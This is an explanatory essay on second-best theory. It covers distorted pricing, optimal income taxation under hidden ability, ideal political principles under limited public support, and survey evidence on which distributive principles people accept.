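In the first row, a little extra time is worth 4 per unit if spent on good 1 (1 divided by 0.25), but only 2.67 if spent on good 2 or leisure. If sector 2 raises its price slightly, people buy less of good 2. Two fifths of the time this frees goes into good 1 and three fifths into leisure, so the freed time is worth 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 2.67 = 3.2 per unit on average, more than the 2.67 it was worth in good 2. When sector 2's price reaches 1.2, time is worth 3 per unit both in good 2 and on average in the other two uses, so raising the price further brings no gain.

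The best price could also be below cost. If sector 1 sold printers and sector 2 sold ink, cheap ink might lead people to buy more of the overpriced printers.

Lipsey and Lancaster put their conclusion too strongly when they wrote that society reaches the second best "only by departing from all other optimum conditions". If we add a third sector like the second, and another logarithm to the objective, the best price in the second and third sectors is 1.2 times cost. The price of good 2 relative to good 3 then still equals their relative cost, so that optimum condition still holds. Economists have worked out which forms of F and G allow the other conditions to hold, but Wiens reports that these forms are very restrictive for an economy with thousands of products.

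We could calculate the 1.2 only because we knew F exactly. Ng has argued that a government that can reach neither the first best nor the second best should, under quite general conditions, follow the first-best rules one at a time. Lipsey rejects this in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory* (2012) because the effect of a policy change depends on the context. He had already advised in *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee* (2007) that practical policy should aim at something narrower than the welfare of the whole community.

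The example gives Ng some support. If sector 2 prices at cost, the monopoly lowers the total by 0.052, and the best price in sector 2 recovers only about a fifth of that. A government that knew sector 2's price was too low and copied the monopolist's price would do worse than by leaving the price alone. But any price between cost and about 1.44 times cost is an improvement, so even rough knowledge of the context would be useful.

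### When the government cannot observe ability

In Lipsey and Lancaster's model, the government can do almost anything except remove the distortion. The textbook chapter *A Brief History of Second-Best Theory* explains that the government can even redistribute income through lump sums, which are taxes and payments that don't depend on anything people do. Economists also use "second best" for problems in which the government can't redistribute this way because it lacks information.

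The standard example is the model in Mirrlees's *An Exploration in the Theory of Optimum Income Taxation* (1971). Everyone in the model has the same tastes, but people differ in skill. Someone with skill n who works a fraction y of the day produces ny, which is their income. The government observes income but not n or y. It wants to maximise total welfare, and in one of Mirrlees's cases each person's welfare is ln x + ln(1 − y), where x is consumption.

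Suppose there are only two people, Ann with a skill of 2 and Ben with a skill of 1.

| | Ann: consumption, work | Ben: consumption, work | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 1, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | −2.079 |
| First best | 0.75, 0.625 | 0.75, 0.25 | −1.844 |
| Best when skill is hidden | 0.92, 0.54 | 0.52, 0.36 | −1.962 |

At the first best, both consume the same amount, but Ann works longer because her time produces more. She therefore ends up worse off than Ben, which Mirrlees calls "an interesting curiosity". (Someone who finds it unfair to Ann has a reason to reject the utilitarian sum, and would not call this allocation the best.)

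Ann can escape this by hiding her skill. Ben is supposed to produce 0.25, which would take Ann an eighth of the day. If she produces only that, the government can't tell her from Ben, and she still gets 0.75 to consume. But total output is then only 0.5, and the government has promised them 1.5 in total.

The government must therefore leave Ann at least as well off as she would be if she imitated Ben. This cuts the transfer from Ann to Ben from 0.5 to about 0.16 and halves the gain in total welfare over having no tax. Stern explains in *On the Specification of Models of Optimum Income Taxation* that this is a second-best problem because people choose how much to work. If the government could identify Ann's skill without affecting her behaviour, it could charge her a lump sum and get the first best.

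Mirrlees had expected the analysis to support high tax rates, but it didn't. With a realistic spread of skills, the highest marginal rate in any of his calculations was 39%. Stern thought these rates were probably too low, because Mirrlees had assumed people substitute leisure for consumption more readily than studies of working hours suggested. So the loss from hidden ability depends a great deal on how people respond to taxes.

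A government can sometimes relax this constraint by learning more. Mirrlees suggested a tax based on hours as well as income, since dividing income by hours reveals a person's skill. In the model, this restores the first best. In practice, people would have a reason to misreport their hours, just as voters may have a reason to misstate their preferences. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (1996) awarded Mirrlees and William Vickrey the Nobel Memorial Prize in economics for their work on incentives when some people know things that others don't.

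### Cars and political ideals

Political philosophers often describe an ideal society first and then ask what to do in the real one. In *The Bioethics of Second Best*, Robert Goodin (2012) thinks the second step is harder than they assume. Suppose your ideal car is a new silver Rolls-Royce, but the dealer has none. You might well prefer a week-old black Jaguar to a new silver Toyota, although the Toyota has two of your ideal car's three features and the Jaguar has none.

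Goodin argues only that the second best does not *necessarily* resemble the first best in any respect. This is weaker than Lipsey and Lancaster's claim. One reason he gives is that people may consider only some of the things they care about, like a buyer who looks only at age and colour. Another is that the things they care about may interact. Education affects health, for example, and health affects employment, so a ministry that pursues one of these alone can easily go wrong.

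The car example depends heavily on how we describe cars. If we list comfort, prestige and engineering instead of make, colour and age, the Jaguar resembles the Rolls-Royce much more than the Toyota does. *The Problem of the Second Best* (Räikkä 2000) examines this sensitivity to description. Goodin had accepted in 1995 that the problem arises mainly when we describe "surface attributes" instead of the values behind them. He concluded that a change in circumstances can alter our choice of institutions but not the values themselves.

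There is also some confusion about when the theorem applies. Goodin warns that if any condition an ideal theory presupposes is missing, all of its recommendations might need to change. In *Assessing Ideal Theories*, Wiens objects that Lipsey and Lancaster's "optimum conditions" are a theory's results, not its assumptions. For example, the absence of monopoly is an assumption, while the equality of price and marginal cost is a result, which a regulator might achieve even where a monopoly exists.

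Rawls similarly assumes a society with no dealings across its borders. The theorem implies that if a society leaves one of his principles unsatisfied, such as equal basic liberties, then satisfying another, such as allowing inequalities only when they benefit the worst off, may no longer be best. It does not imply that his principles fail once people trade with foreigners. Wiens seems right about this. Goodin's broader warning could still be true, but it needs a separate argument.

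### Whether the theorem reaches abstract principles

In his 2019 paper, Wiens argues that the theorem applies to more than institutions. It concerns maximisation in general, so the x's could be freedom, equality and security instead of goods. F would then measure how good a society is overall, and G would describe how far the three values conflict. Wiens distinguishes level principles, which specify how much of a value the ideal society has, from ratio principles, which specify the balance between two values. He concludes that a society that can't satisfy one ratio principle should not necessarily satisfy the others.

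His own example doesn't establish this. The value of a society is e × f × s, where e is equality, f is freedom and s is security, and the constraint is f + e²s² = 1. The ideal society has f = 0.67 and e = s = 0.76. Its two ratio principles are f/s = 2se² and f/e = 2es². Wiens supposes that society must have double the first ratio. He shows that the best society then violates the second principle too, even though he writes that nothing prevents society from satisfying it. But both principles are rearrangements of f = 2e²s², so a society that breaks one must also break the other.

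The pricing example works better. Let x₁ be equality, x₂ security and l freedom, and suppose they compete for the same resources and must add up to 1. The ideal society has a third of each, and so equal amounts of freedom and security. Now suppose society must have 1.5 times as much freedom as equality. It could still have equal amounts of freedom and security, at 0.375 each, but the best it can do is 0.267 of equality, 0.333 of security and 0.4 of freedom, which is 1.2 times as much freedom as security.

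So the theorem does apply to principles about the balance between values. Goodin is still right that something stays fixed, namely F, which contains the judgement of how much each value matters. Only the principles people derived from F change. This matters because politicians and citizens usually know those principles ("liberty and security deserve equal weight") and have never tried to write down F.

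Wiens also limits the theorem. He argues that it gives a reason to expect surprising departures from the ideal only when a constraint blocks a ratio principle. If society can't have enough of one value, or if one value becomes more costly in terms of the others, he thinks the changes are what we would expect. (A public that refuses to endorse a principle might create any of these constraints.)

His example of a limit on one value is a cap of 0.6 on equality. The best society then has the same freedom and 0.96 of security. But this cap doesn't make the best society any worse, because equality and security enter his formulas only as a product, and 0.6 × 0.96 equals 0.76 × 0.76 after rounding. We can test the claim with the pricing example, where a cap of 0.2 on equality does make the best society worse. That society has 0.4 of freedom and 0.4 of security, which are still equal, as Wiens would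 predict.

But this depends on the form of F. Suppose a town has 12 units to spend on police, courts and parks. Police and courts are useful only together, so the town maximises ln(the smaller of police and courts) + ln(parks). The ideal is 3 units of police, 3 of courts and 6 of parks. If the town has only enough judges for 1 unit of courts, it should cut police to 1 and raise parks to 10. Although the cap applies only to courts, it raises the best ratio of parks to police from 2 to 10.

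Wiens could rightly reply that nobody who understands policing would find this surprising, but then the surprise depends on how well people understand F, not only on the kind of constraint. The same goes for changes in cost. In his example, raising the cost of equality and security lowers each from 0.76 to 0.64 and leaves freedom at 0.67. We can predict this if we know F and the new costs, but not if we know only what the ideal society looked like.

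Getting close to an ideal can mean having nearly the ideal amounts of everything, or satisfying as many of the ideal's conditions as possible. In the pricing example, the second best gives people exactly the ideal amount of good 2, one third, while pricing at cost gives them 0.375. Pricing at cost looks closer to the ideal only if we count how many of the original conditions it satisfies. Since F is continuous, a society that gets the amounts of everything close enough to the ideal will be nearly as good as the ideal. Satisfying as many separate principles as possible doesn't guarantee this.

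## Can the best principle be unusable because too few people accept it?

A monopoly can put the first best out of a society's reach, and so can a public that refuses to go along with it. The argument has four steps:

1. A principle governs a society only if enough people support it or comply with it.
2. If there is no dictator, nobody can make up for missing support by giving orders.
3. The principle that would be best if everyone followed it may not have enough support.
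4. So the best principle may be unusable, and the society should use the best of the principles that do have enough support. This is the second-best principle.

A dictator here is someone with the political power to impose a principle regardless of what everyone else thinks. Arrow's formal condition doesn't exclude such a ruler, who might, for example, impose the utilitarian sum.

Step 2 is too strong if read literally. Democracies give orders all the time, and they collect taxes from people who voted against them. But somebody has to be willing to collect the taxes, and a government that loses too much support loses the next election. Even a dictator needs soldiers who obey. So command can replace some support in any society, but how much it can replace varies.

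### Feasibility, stability and legitimacy

One reason to require that people endorse a principle is that it may not work without their cooperation. A rule that people must give a third of their income to strangers achieves very little if they hide the money.

A principle can also be unstable, working at first and then losing its support. Rawls worried about what he called the strains of commitment. He thought people should not agree to a principle that they will be unable to honour once they find out what they must give up. Hinsch (2011), in *Ideal Justice and Rational Dissent*, describes a different danger that Rawls also considered. Even if everyone obeys just rules, a long series of fair transactions can concentrate wealth and power until the society is no longer just, so a just society may need inheritance taxes.

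Legitimacy is about whether anyone may impose the principle, even if it would work and last. The philosopher Philip Pettit distinguishes social justice, which concerns how citizens stand toward each other, from political justice, which concerns whether they share control over their government. A kind and competent despot might achieve social justice but could not provide political justice.

These reasons call for different kinds of support. Feasibility requires only that people comply, even if only out of fear, and stability requires that they keep complying. Legitimacy requires that they accept the principle, or at least have good reason to. People can vote for a tax and then evade it, or vote against it and pay in full, so a single figure for "support" can be misleading.

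### Three principles and two ways to choose

Suppose a society is choosing between three principles about how much the better off must give up for the worse off. One of them, P1, would produce the most welfare if everyone followed it, but it has the fewest supporters. If nobody follows the chosen principle, welfare is 20.

| Principle | Welfare if everyone follows it | Support | Welfare if only supporters follow it |
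|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 100 | 35% | 48 |
| P2 | 85 | 60% | 59 |
| P3 | 70 | 90% | 65 |

The society could choose the best principle that a majority accepts. This rules out P1, and P2 beats P3 by 85 to 70. Or it could weight each outcome by the share of people who will comply. P1 then scores 0.35 × 100 + 0.65 × 20 = 48, P2 scores 59 and P3 scores 65, so the society would choose P3.

The results differ because of the 40% who reject P2. The majority test assumes that they will all obey once they lose the vote, and the weighted total assumes that none of them will. Neither seems realistic. If the law can get a share e of each principle's opponents to comply, the totals are

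P1: 48 + 52e  
P2: 59 + 26e  
P3: 65 + 5e.

P3 is best when e is below about 0.29, P2 is best when e is between about 0.29 and 0.42, and P1 is best when e is higher. When e is 1, the values are again 100, 85 and 70, so a dictator who could make everyone comply would choose P1.

In a democracy, P1 also has to win a vote, however good the police are. The majority test therefore determines who gets to use the law, while the weighted total measures what happens afterwards. A society that cares about both could choose the principle with the highest total among those that win a majority. It would pick P2 if the law can move at least 29% of the opponents, and P3 otherwise.

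The choice also depends on how bad failure is, and a society can choose a more ambitious principle when failure does less harm. If non-compliance yielded 50 instead of 20, the weighted totals would be 67.5, 71 and 68, and P2 would have the highest total even with no enforcement.

The weighted total also assumes that each person's compliance does the same amount of good, whatever others do. Bailey (1997), in *Utilitarianism, Institutions, and Justice*, points out that no choice has consequences in isolation, and that one person's contribution may achieve something only if others contribute too. Suppose all the benefit comes from dealings between two people who must both comply. We must then square the share of supporters, which lowers the totals to about 30, 43 and 61 and makes P3's lead much larger.

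### How an enforcer changes the agreement

The game theorist Ken Binmore thinks that enforcement affects which principle people would agree on. *The Origins of Fair Play* (Binmore 2007) starts from Rawls's original position, in which people choose terms without knowing who they will be. Binmore argues that they will reach a utilitarian agreement, as Harsanyi thought, if an outside agency will enforce it, but an egalitarian one if nobody will.

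Suppose Ann and Ben can either gain 10 and 2 respectively or gain 5 each, and society weights their gains equally. Under a utilitarian agreement, they choose the first option because its total is 12 rather than 10. But once Ben learns that he is the one who gets 2, he has a reason to back out, and without an enforcer nobody can make him keep the agreement. If they gain 5 each, neither has this reason to back out.

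Harsanyi relied on "moral commitment" to keep people to the agreement, and Rawls on a "natural duty". Binmore thinks we are not entitled to invent such commitments or duties. The officials of a modern state, whom we might expect to enforce the agreement, are also people with their own interests. Ślepowroński, in *Fairness, Game Theory and Public Policy*, calls the resulting position a cautious egalitarianism.

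Binmore seems right that we can't assume an enforcer exists. But he considers only perfect enforcement and none, and most real states are somewhere in between, with courts and elections that keep officials partly in check. His theory is also about small problems, such as who goes through a door first or who washes the dishes. He says our sense of fairness did not evolve for use at the scale of a nation state, so we should be careful about applying his conclusion to a tax system.

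### Using the best principle in secret

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick considered secrecy as a way around a lack of public support. In a passage of his *Methods of Ethics*, included in Pomona College's *Utilitarianism as an esoteric doctrine*, he discussed exceptions to ordinary moral rules, for instance for people of unusual intellect or character. A community of enlightened utilitarians would accept such exceptions, but in the actual community, announcing them might weaken people's respect for the rules and do more harm than good. Sidgwick concluded that it may be right to do secretly, or to recommend privately, what it would be wrong to advocate openly. He added that utilitarians should keep this opinion fairly secret too.

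In our example, officials would teach P3 in public and secretly apply P1. Suppose this produces 100 if nobody finds out and 20 if the public does. The expected total is then higher than P3's 65 if the chance of discovery is below about 44%. Journalists and disgruntled civil servants may well make the chance higher than that, and officials can't secretly apply a principle that needs the public's help. But if the scheme is wrong even when nobody finds out, welfare totals don't explain why.

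Bernard Williams called this view "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors. He objected that a small elite knows the real principle and manages everyone else. De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2010) defend Sidgwick in *Secrecy in consequentialism*, arguing that his view helps to explain why we should accept consequentialism, the view that we should judge actions by their consequences, even if we disapprove of some of its implications. This may explain our disapproval well, but citizens still cannot hold officials to a principle they have never heard of.

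Goodin offers another possible reply in *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy*. He accepts that nobody wants to run their private life by calculating utilities, but thinks utilitarianism is a good guide for public officials. He may be right, but this only supports having utilitarian officials, who could be open about their principle.

The philosopher Peter Singer has a milder version of Sidgwick's idea, which Pomona College reprints alongside it. He argues that if a very demanding morality makes people give up on morality altogether, we should advocate a less demanding one, even though the demanding one may still be true. This is roughly our case of believing in P1 while campaigning for P3, and it doesn't require deception. A charity can ask for 1% of people's income while admitting that it thinks they should give more.

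### Publicity and reasons that everyone has

Rawls excludes secret principles from the start. In what he calls a well-ordered society, everyone accepts the same principles of justice for shared reasons, people and institutions comply with them, and everyone knows all this. Hinsch explains that Rawls uses this idea both as a simplification that helps work out the principles and as a moral ideal.

Rawls assumes full compliance at the first stage, so P1's 35% support today does not count against it there. He is more interested in whether a society that already lived by a principle would keep supporting it. That support could be higher or lower than support today. P1 might be popular with people who grew up under it, and people who like the idea of P3 now might stop supporting it once they had to live under it.

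Gaus's *Précis*, a summary of his book *The Order of Public Reason*, starts from the way people use moral rules to make demands on each other. If I demand that you follow a rule you have no reason of your own to accept, I am simply telling you to obey me, and Gaus calls such a morality authoritarian. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Order of Public Reason*, a review of the book, states his condition that a rule binds people only if every "Member of the Public" endorses it. These members are moderately idealised versions of actual people, so we can't find out what they would endorse just by taking a poll.

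This is much stricter than a majority test. Even P3 fails if the 10% who oppose it really have no good reason to accept it. But Gaus asks people to compare a rule with having no rule at all, which makes the test easier to pass. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal, after suitable reflection, have these rankings:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | P1 | P2 | P3 | No rule |
| Ben | P2 | P3 | No rule | P1 |
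| Cal | P3 | P2 | No rule | P1 |

P2 and P3 both pass, because everyone prefers each of them to no rule, but P1 fails. Gaus thinks the group can settle on P2 or P3 without first agreeing on a procedure for choosing. If most people already follow P2, Cal does better to join them than to be the only person following P3. Once people have settled on a rule in this way, it has an authority that a merely possible rule lacks.

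According to Gaus, no rule that passes his test is better than another from an impartial point of view. Someone who compares welfare will find this hard to accept. If history had led the group to P3 instead of P2, welfare would be 70 instead of 85, and Gaus could not call that a loss. His test also gives a lot of power to people who would be content with no rule, since any one of them can block a principle that would greatly help everyone else. He accepts that government would have a much smaller agenda than it has now.

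### Does unpopularity make a principle false?

We might conclude that P1 was never the right principle. Miller (2013) comes close to this in *Justice for Earthlings*. He thinks philosophers should pay more attention to how people think about fairness, and should defend only principles that are feasible to apply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract* describes a related view, on which a principle is justified by the fact that everyone would agree to it, not by their reasons for agreeing. On this view, a principle that people would reject has no justification, so we can't call it a good principle.

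David Estlund disagrees. In *Utopophobia* (2014), he answers the objection that people will never live up to a theory of justice by saying, "I never said they would." He points out that an action can be easy and still extremely unlikely. For example, he could easily dance like a chicken during a lecture, but he almost certainly won't.

The case is harder when people can't bring themselves to do what a principle requires. Estlund (2011), in *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy*, imagines that Bill dumps his rubbish by the roadside because he is too selfish to do otherwise. We would not say that his selfishness makes the dumping permissible. We should judge Nina and Kim the same way if they are just as selfish, even if everyone else is too.

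Estlund applies this to an economy that the political theorist Joseph Carens designed. The state taxes and redistributes until all incomes are equal, but everyone still works as productively as they can. Suppose each of 100 people produces 10 with full effort and 2 without. If everyone makes the effort, each gets 10. But one person's effort adds 8 to the total and only 0.08 to their own income, so if people care mainly about their own income, they won't make the effort and everyone will get 2.

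It would be foolish to set up this economy among such people. Estlund agrees, and says that any proposal that ignores how people will behave is worthless. But he distinguishes the proposal "build these institutions" from the principle "build these institutions and comply with them". The principle can be correct even if carrying out the proposal would be a disaster. Similarly, a professor who never finishes anything perhaps shouldn't agree to write a book review, even though he ought to agree and then write it.

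So Estlund can recommend P3 to a parliament and still believe that justice requires P1. The four-step argument depends on a distinction like this, because P3 can be second best only if P1 is still the best after people have rejected it. The distinction also matters in practice, because a society that redefined P3 as the best would lose its reason to look for ways to increase support for P1.

Critics have attacked the claim that Bill can take care of his rubbish even if he can't bring himself to do it. Estlund thinks people can do something if they would tend to succeed by trying and not giving up. Wiens challenged this part of the argument, and Estlund (2015) defends it in *Reply to Wiens*. Southwood thinks Estlund's objection to letting human nature limit what we can require of people fails, but points to a better objection.

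Estlund also grants that a principle can be too demanding. In Carens's economy, composers would be expected to give up music for better-paid work. If that is unreasonable, it is because composing is worth doing, not because composers are stubborn. Some of the 65% who reject P1 may have noticed that it is too demanding, so their opposition is a reason to check whether P1 is wrong, though it doesn't prove that it is.

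### When support is a poor guide

Support for a principle can change. Suppose that living under P2 for five years would raise its support from 60% to 80%, and so its weighted total to 72. Compared with choosing P3, the society would lose 6 a year for five years and then gain 7 a year, so it would come out ahead after just over four more years. Hinsch compares this to hiking, where the path to the summit sometimes goes downhill. Choosing the popular principle now can also make a better one harder to reach. Lenin opposed trade unionism on such grounds, because higher wages would make revolution less likely. Hinsch does not endorse Lenin's strategy, which shows the danger of this reasoning, since anyone who wants to impose an unpopular principle can predict that people will come to like it.

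People can also manipulate the figures. Suppose P2 really has 70% support, for a weighted total of 65.5, just ahead of P3. If a tenth of the population falsely announce that they will not comply with P2, its apparent total drops to 59. The society then chooses P3, which may be what those people wanted if it asks less of them. A society that always adapts its principles to expected non-compliance rewards people for threatening not to comply.

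A principle can also win support if its proponents remove everything that people object to, but little of it may then remain. Hinsch discusses the Noachidic laws, which rabbis regarded as a minimum that binds all human beings. They forbid murder and theft, but also idolatry and blasphemy, so even this minimum is controversial. He also retells a story by Bertolt Brecht in which Herr Keuner tries to trim a laurel into a globe and keeps cutting until the gardener asks where the laurel has gone. Even when everyone accepts a principle, they may apply it differently. Nearly everyone supports equal treatment, for example, but people disagree about whether quotas violate it.

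Prejudice is a more serious problem. Estlund mentions men who cannot stand to be at a business meeting with a woman. If there are enough such men, a rule against discrimination may have little support, and both methods of choosing could reject it. We might decide not to count opposition that rests on prejudice. That makes sense if we require endorsement to make a principle legitimate, because these men have no good complaint against the rule. It doesn't make the rule more feasible, because the men can still walk out of meetings even if we don't count their opposition. The society may have to enforce the rule more strongly, within limits. As Estlund says, we should not lock up bigots to re-educate them, even if it would work, but that doesn't make their bigotry just.

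Binmore doubts that campaigning against slavery would have done any good in the ancient world, since even Aristotle believed that some people were slaves by nature. He thinks reformers should first work out which changes are possible and only then ask which is best. This is often sensible, but a reform can hardly gain support if nobody argues for it before it is popular. It also matters whose support he counts. If a third of the population are slaves who all oppose slavery, a system that 90% of free people support has the support of only 60% of the population.

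### Who decides how much support is enough?

The support threshold largely determines which principle wins. In our example, P1 wins if the threshold is 35% or lower, P2 wins if it is above 35% but no higher than 60%, and P3 wins if it is above 60% but no higher than 90%. Above 90%, no principle qualifies. People therefore have a reason to favour a threshold that lets their preferred principle win.

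A threshold is also a principle for governing society, so by step 1 it needs enough support too. We could vote on it, but that vote would need its own threshold. Hinsch points out that if we had to settle every disputed question of justice by voting, we would have to vote on how to vote, and then on how to hold that vote, without end.

One response is to look for a threshold that meets its own standard. Suppose 55% of people think a simple majority is enough, and 45% want two thirds. Then a simple majority passes its own test and two thirds does not. But if the percentages are reversed, both fail, because a simple majority has only 45% support and two thirds has only 55%. Passing also does little to justify a rule, since a rule that lets the oldest person decide everything passes if that person supports it.

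Hinsch concludes that we need some judgement, not itself decided by a vote, about what makes a procedure fair. Majority rule gives no advantage to any person or option, but the same is true of a lottery, so these two merits can't be the whole case for majority rule. He adds that some liberties, such as freedom of religion, must be protected from majorities.

Gaus can avoid the regress by starting from rules that people already follow and have reason to accept. Most real societies probably avoid it this way, because they inherit a way of voting and rarely reopen the question. But an inherited procedure may favour whoever designed it, and the people it harms will want to know why its results should be final.

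### Whose values are in the numbers?

We have treated 100, 85 and 70 as facts about the three principles, but somebody had to decide how to combine people's welfare. Suppose there are two equally large groups:

| Principle | Welfare in the first group | Welfare in the second group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 160 | 40 | 100 |
| P2 | 110 | 60 | 85 |
| P3 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

A utilitarian says that P1 is the best principle but the public won't accept it, while someone who follows maximin says that P3 is the best and the public is right to support it. They can agree about everyone's welfare and about what percentage of people accept each principle, and still disagree about whether the society has settled for a second-best principle.

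A Bergson–Samuelson function can't settle this, because somebody still has to decide whose values go into it. They could be the adviser's, the government's or the citizens', but citizens disagree. If each citizen has a separate function, there may be many best principles, and combining the functions into one brings back the problems of social choice. If the function contains only values that all citizens accept, the gap between the best principle and the accepted one will be much smaller, but the function will settle far fewer questions.

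Binmore says that his ideas about a better society are accidents of his upbringing and have no moral authority behind them, and that the same is true of everyone else's. Estlund could reply that a belief can be true whatever caused it. Even so, an economist who chooses one function to maximize and treats public opinion as a constraint is making their own values the goal and everyone else's a limit on reaching it. Citizens who support P3 could do the reverse, with maximin as the goal and the economist's opposition as one of the constraints.

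## Which distributive principles do people accept?

The levels of support for P1, P2 and P3 were hypothetical. Economists get real figures by asking people to divide money, compare incomes or choose between tax systems. The results suggest that few people like the utilitarian sum or maximin best, but many like a mixture of principles.

### Choosing a tax system

Weinzierl (2012), in *The Promise of Positive Optimal Taxation*, asked 381 Americans on Mechanical Turk to imagine they were policymakers and rank seven tax systems. He derived most of the systems from a version of Mirrlees's model, giving the government a different aim each time. One aim was equal sacrifice, which John Stuart Mill favoured. It requires taxes to lower everyone's welfare by the same amount, compared with paying no tax. If welfare rises with the logarithm of consumption, as Weinzierl assumed, losing a given percentage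 of consumption lowers everyone's welfare by the same amount, so equal sacrifice requires a roughly flat tax.

| System | Tax rate, poorest fifth | Tax rate, middle fifth | Tax rate, top 1% | Ranked first by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | −895% | −14% | 81% | 9% |
| Utilitarian sum | −731% | −9% | 79% | 10% |
| Three mixtures of the sum and equal sacrifice | −504% to −260% | 16% | 35% to 59% | 48% |
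| Equal sacrifice | 14% | 14% | 12% | about 20% |
| Same payment from everyone | 97% | 18% | 2% | about 12% |

A negative rate means that the government pays the household. When respondents chose between only the utilitarian system and equal sacrifice, 42% preferred the utilitarian system. When Weinzierl asked directly how to distribute the sacrifice from taxes, 33% wanted it to be equal, 19% wanted the poor to sacrifice nothing, and 48% chose something in between.

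The sample was not representative. A bigger problem is that people saw incomes and tax rates, not welfare. The utilitarian system takes 79% from the top 1% partly because the model assumes that people hardly change how much they work. If they responded ten times as strongly, the rate would be closer to 54%. Weinzierl thinks his assumption made the utilitarian system look more attractive, because redistribution then reduces total income very little. But people who didn't believe the assumption could reject the system and still accept the principle of maximizing total utility.

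### Combining two principles

Equal sacrifice identifies a best outcome but doesn't rank the others, so Weinzierl needed a way to combine it with the utilitarian sum. He has the government minimise

(1 − α) × utilitarian loss + α × equal-sacrifice loss,

where α is the weight on equal sacrifice. The utilitarian loss is the gap between actual total welfare and the highest total the economy could produce. The equal-sacrifice loss depends on how far people fall below the welfare they would have under equal sacrifice. He squares each shortfall, so large ones count disproportionately, and gives little or no credit for gains.

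Suppose equal sacrifice would leave Ann with a welfare of 12 and Ben with 4. The government can take up to 3 more from Ann, and Ben gains 2 for every 1 she loses. A utilitarian would take all 3, while a defender of equal sacrifice would take nothing. If the government takes t, the utilitarian loss is 3 − t and the equal-sacrifice loss is t². If the equal-sacrifice loss has a weight of α = 0.2, the combined loss is 0.8(3 − t) + 0.2t², which is lowest when t = 2.

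This doesn't mean that equal sacrifice has a fifth of the influence, because its influence also depends on how we scale the losses. If we double Ann's shortfall before squaring it, the best t drops to 0.5 with the same α. Weinzierl acknowledges that he had no direct evidence for the multiplier he used. Somebody has to choose how to weigh one principle's losses against another's, much as somebody has to choose how to weigh Ann's losses against Ben's.

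### Taxing tall people

Weinzierl uses the mixed objective to explain why governments don't tax people for being tall. Tall people earn more on average, and people can't change their height to avoid the tax. A utilitarian government that can't observe ability should therefore tax tall people more. Economists call a trait that affects taxes in this way a tag.

Weinzierl divided Americans into 12 groups by height, gender and race. Under the utilitarian sum, tall white men, the best-paid group, would pay an extra 10.5% of their income because of these traits. With α = 0.2, the weight in the most popular system, they would pay an extra 0.8%. Ordinary redistribution shrinks much less, with the average tax rate on the highest earners falling from 53% to 47%. The difference arises because a height tax makes two people of equal ability sacrifice different amounts.

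Blindness predicts low earnings much more reliably than height does, so under the model blind people should still receive a payment worth about 16% of their income. That is roughly $376 a year, close to the value of American tax relief for blind people in the mid-1980s.

The match with policy is impressive, but the survey only modestly supports the explanation. Among people who preferred equal sacrifice to the utilitarian system, 82% opposed a height tax, but so did 75% of those who preferred the utilitarian system, so most of the opposition probably has some other source. About half of the utilitarian group and more than two thirds of the equal-sacrifice group also opposed a tax break for blind people, although the model implies there should be one.

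### Inequality from luck

People may accept inequality because they think the rich have earned their money, or because redistribution discourages work. Weinzierl (2016), in *Popular Acceptance of Inequality due to Brute Luck*, removed both reasons in a survey of nearly 2,500 Americans, again on Mechanical Turk. In the survey's scenario, two people can invest in a project that costs $18,000. Purely by luck, person A will get $60,000 from it and person B $30,000. If A pays $24,000, which covers the cost and gives B $6,000, both end up with $36,000. This is the best division under maximin, and also under the utilitarian sum if an extra dollar matters less to people who have more.

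Only about 24% of respondents equalised fully. Another 18% had A and B pay in proportion to what they got ($12,000 and $6,000), and 42% chose something between these two. (These figures leave out 197 people who had A pay less than B or more than $24,000.)

Weinzierl then asked why A should pay more. Given two possible reasons, 71% preferred "A benefits more from the project" and 29% preferred "money matters less to A". But 91% accepted the first reason and 63% accepted the second, so more than half must have accepted both.

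Support for full equality depended heavily on how Weinzierl presented the problem. It was 5% when people saw only what A and B would pay, 35% when they saw only what each would end up with, and almost 50% when they picked from a short list. Quoting any one of these figures as *the* level of support for equality would therefore be misleading. Person B is also not poor in this example, and he expects people would transfer more to someone in dire need.

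### Choosing without knowing your position

Norman Frohlich, Joe Oppenheimer and Cheryl Eavey turned Rawls's original position into an experiment in the 1980s. Small groups of students discussed several principles for distributing income and had to agree on one before they learned which income class they would be in. They then received a small payment that depended on their class and the principle.

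Most groups chose to maximise average income as long as nobody fell below a floor. Hardly any chose maximin, which makes the poorest class as well off as possible. Suppose three policies give the poorest class £10,000, £14,000 and £15,000, with average incomes of £30,000, £28,000 and £20,000 respectively. Maximising the average selects the first policy, maximin selects the third, and maximising the average with a floor of £12,000 selects the second.

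The researchers concluded, in a passage Weinzierl quotes, that "principles are much like economic goods", because people will give up some of one to get more of another. This is a problem for Rawls's prediction that people would agree on maximin. But the groups also had to choose how high to set the floor, and a floor of £15,000 would have selected the same policy as maximin. Participants in the laboratory also risked losing only a few dollars, whereas Rawls expected people to be so cautious because they could spend a lifetime in poverty.

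It is also unclear how much we can infer from these choices about what people would support when they are not imagining themselves behind a veil of ignorance. *Empirical research on ethical preferences* (Schokkaert and Tarroux, 2021) reviews evidence that people choose differently behind the veil than they do as planners deciding for others.

### Support for prioritarianism

Schokkaert and Tarroux's main subject is whether people accept prioritarianism. One of its building blocks is the transfer principle, which says that moving income from a richer person to a poorer one is an improvement if the richer one stays richer. Yoram Amiel and Frank Cowell asked 620 students in Germany, Sweden, Britain and Israel which of these lists of incomes would make a community better off:

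- 1, 4, 7, 10, 13
- 1, 5, 6, 10, 13

The second list moves 1 from the middle person to the second poorest. Only 47% of answers agreed with the transfer principle, and 33% did when the question described it in words.

One explanation is that the transfer leaves the poorest person further behind the next poorest. If falling behind makes the poorest person's life worse, a prioritarian could reject the transfer too, since prioritarianism is about welfare, not income. Utilitarians also normally favour such transfers, so the result counts against a common way of applying both theories. It doesn't show which theory people prefer.

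Other studies estimate how much people dislike inequality. They often assume that an extra euro is worth 1/yᵉ to society if it goes to someone with income y, where a higher e means more concern for the poor. If one person has €800 a month and another has €3,300, giving the euro to the poorer person is worth about twice as much when e is 0.5, and about 70 times as much when e is 3.

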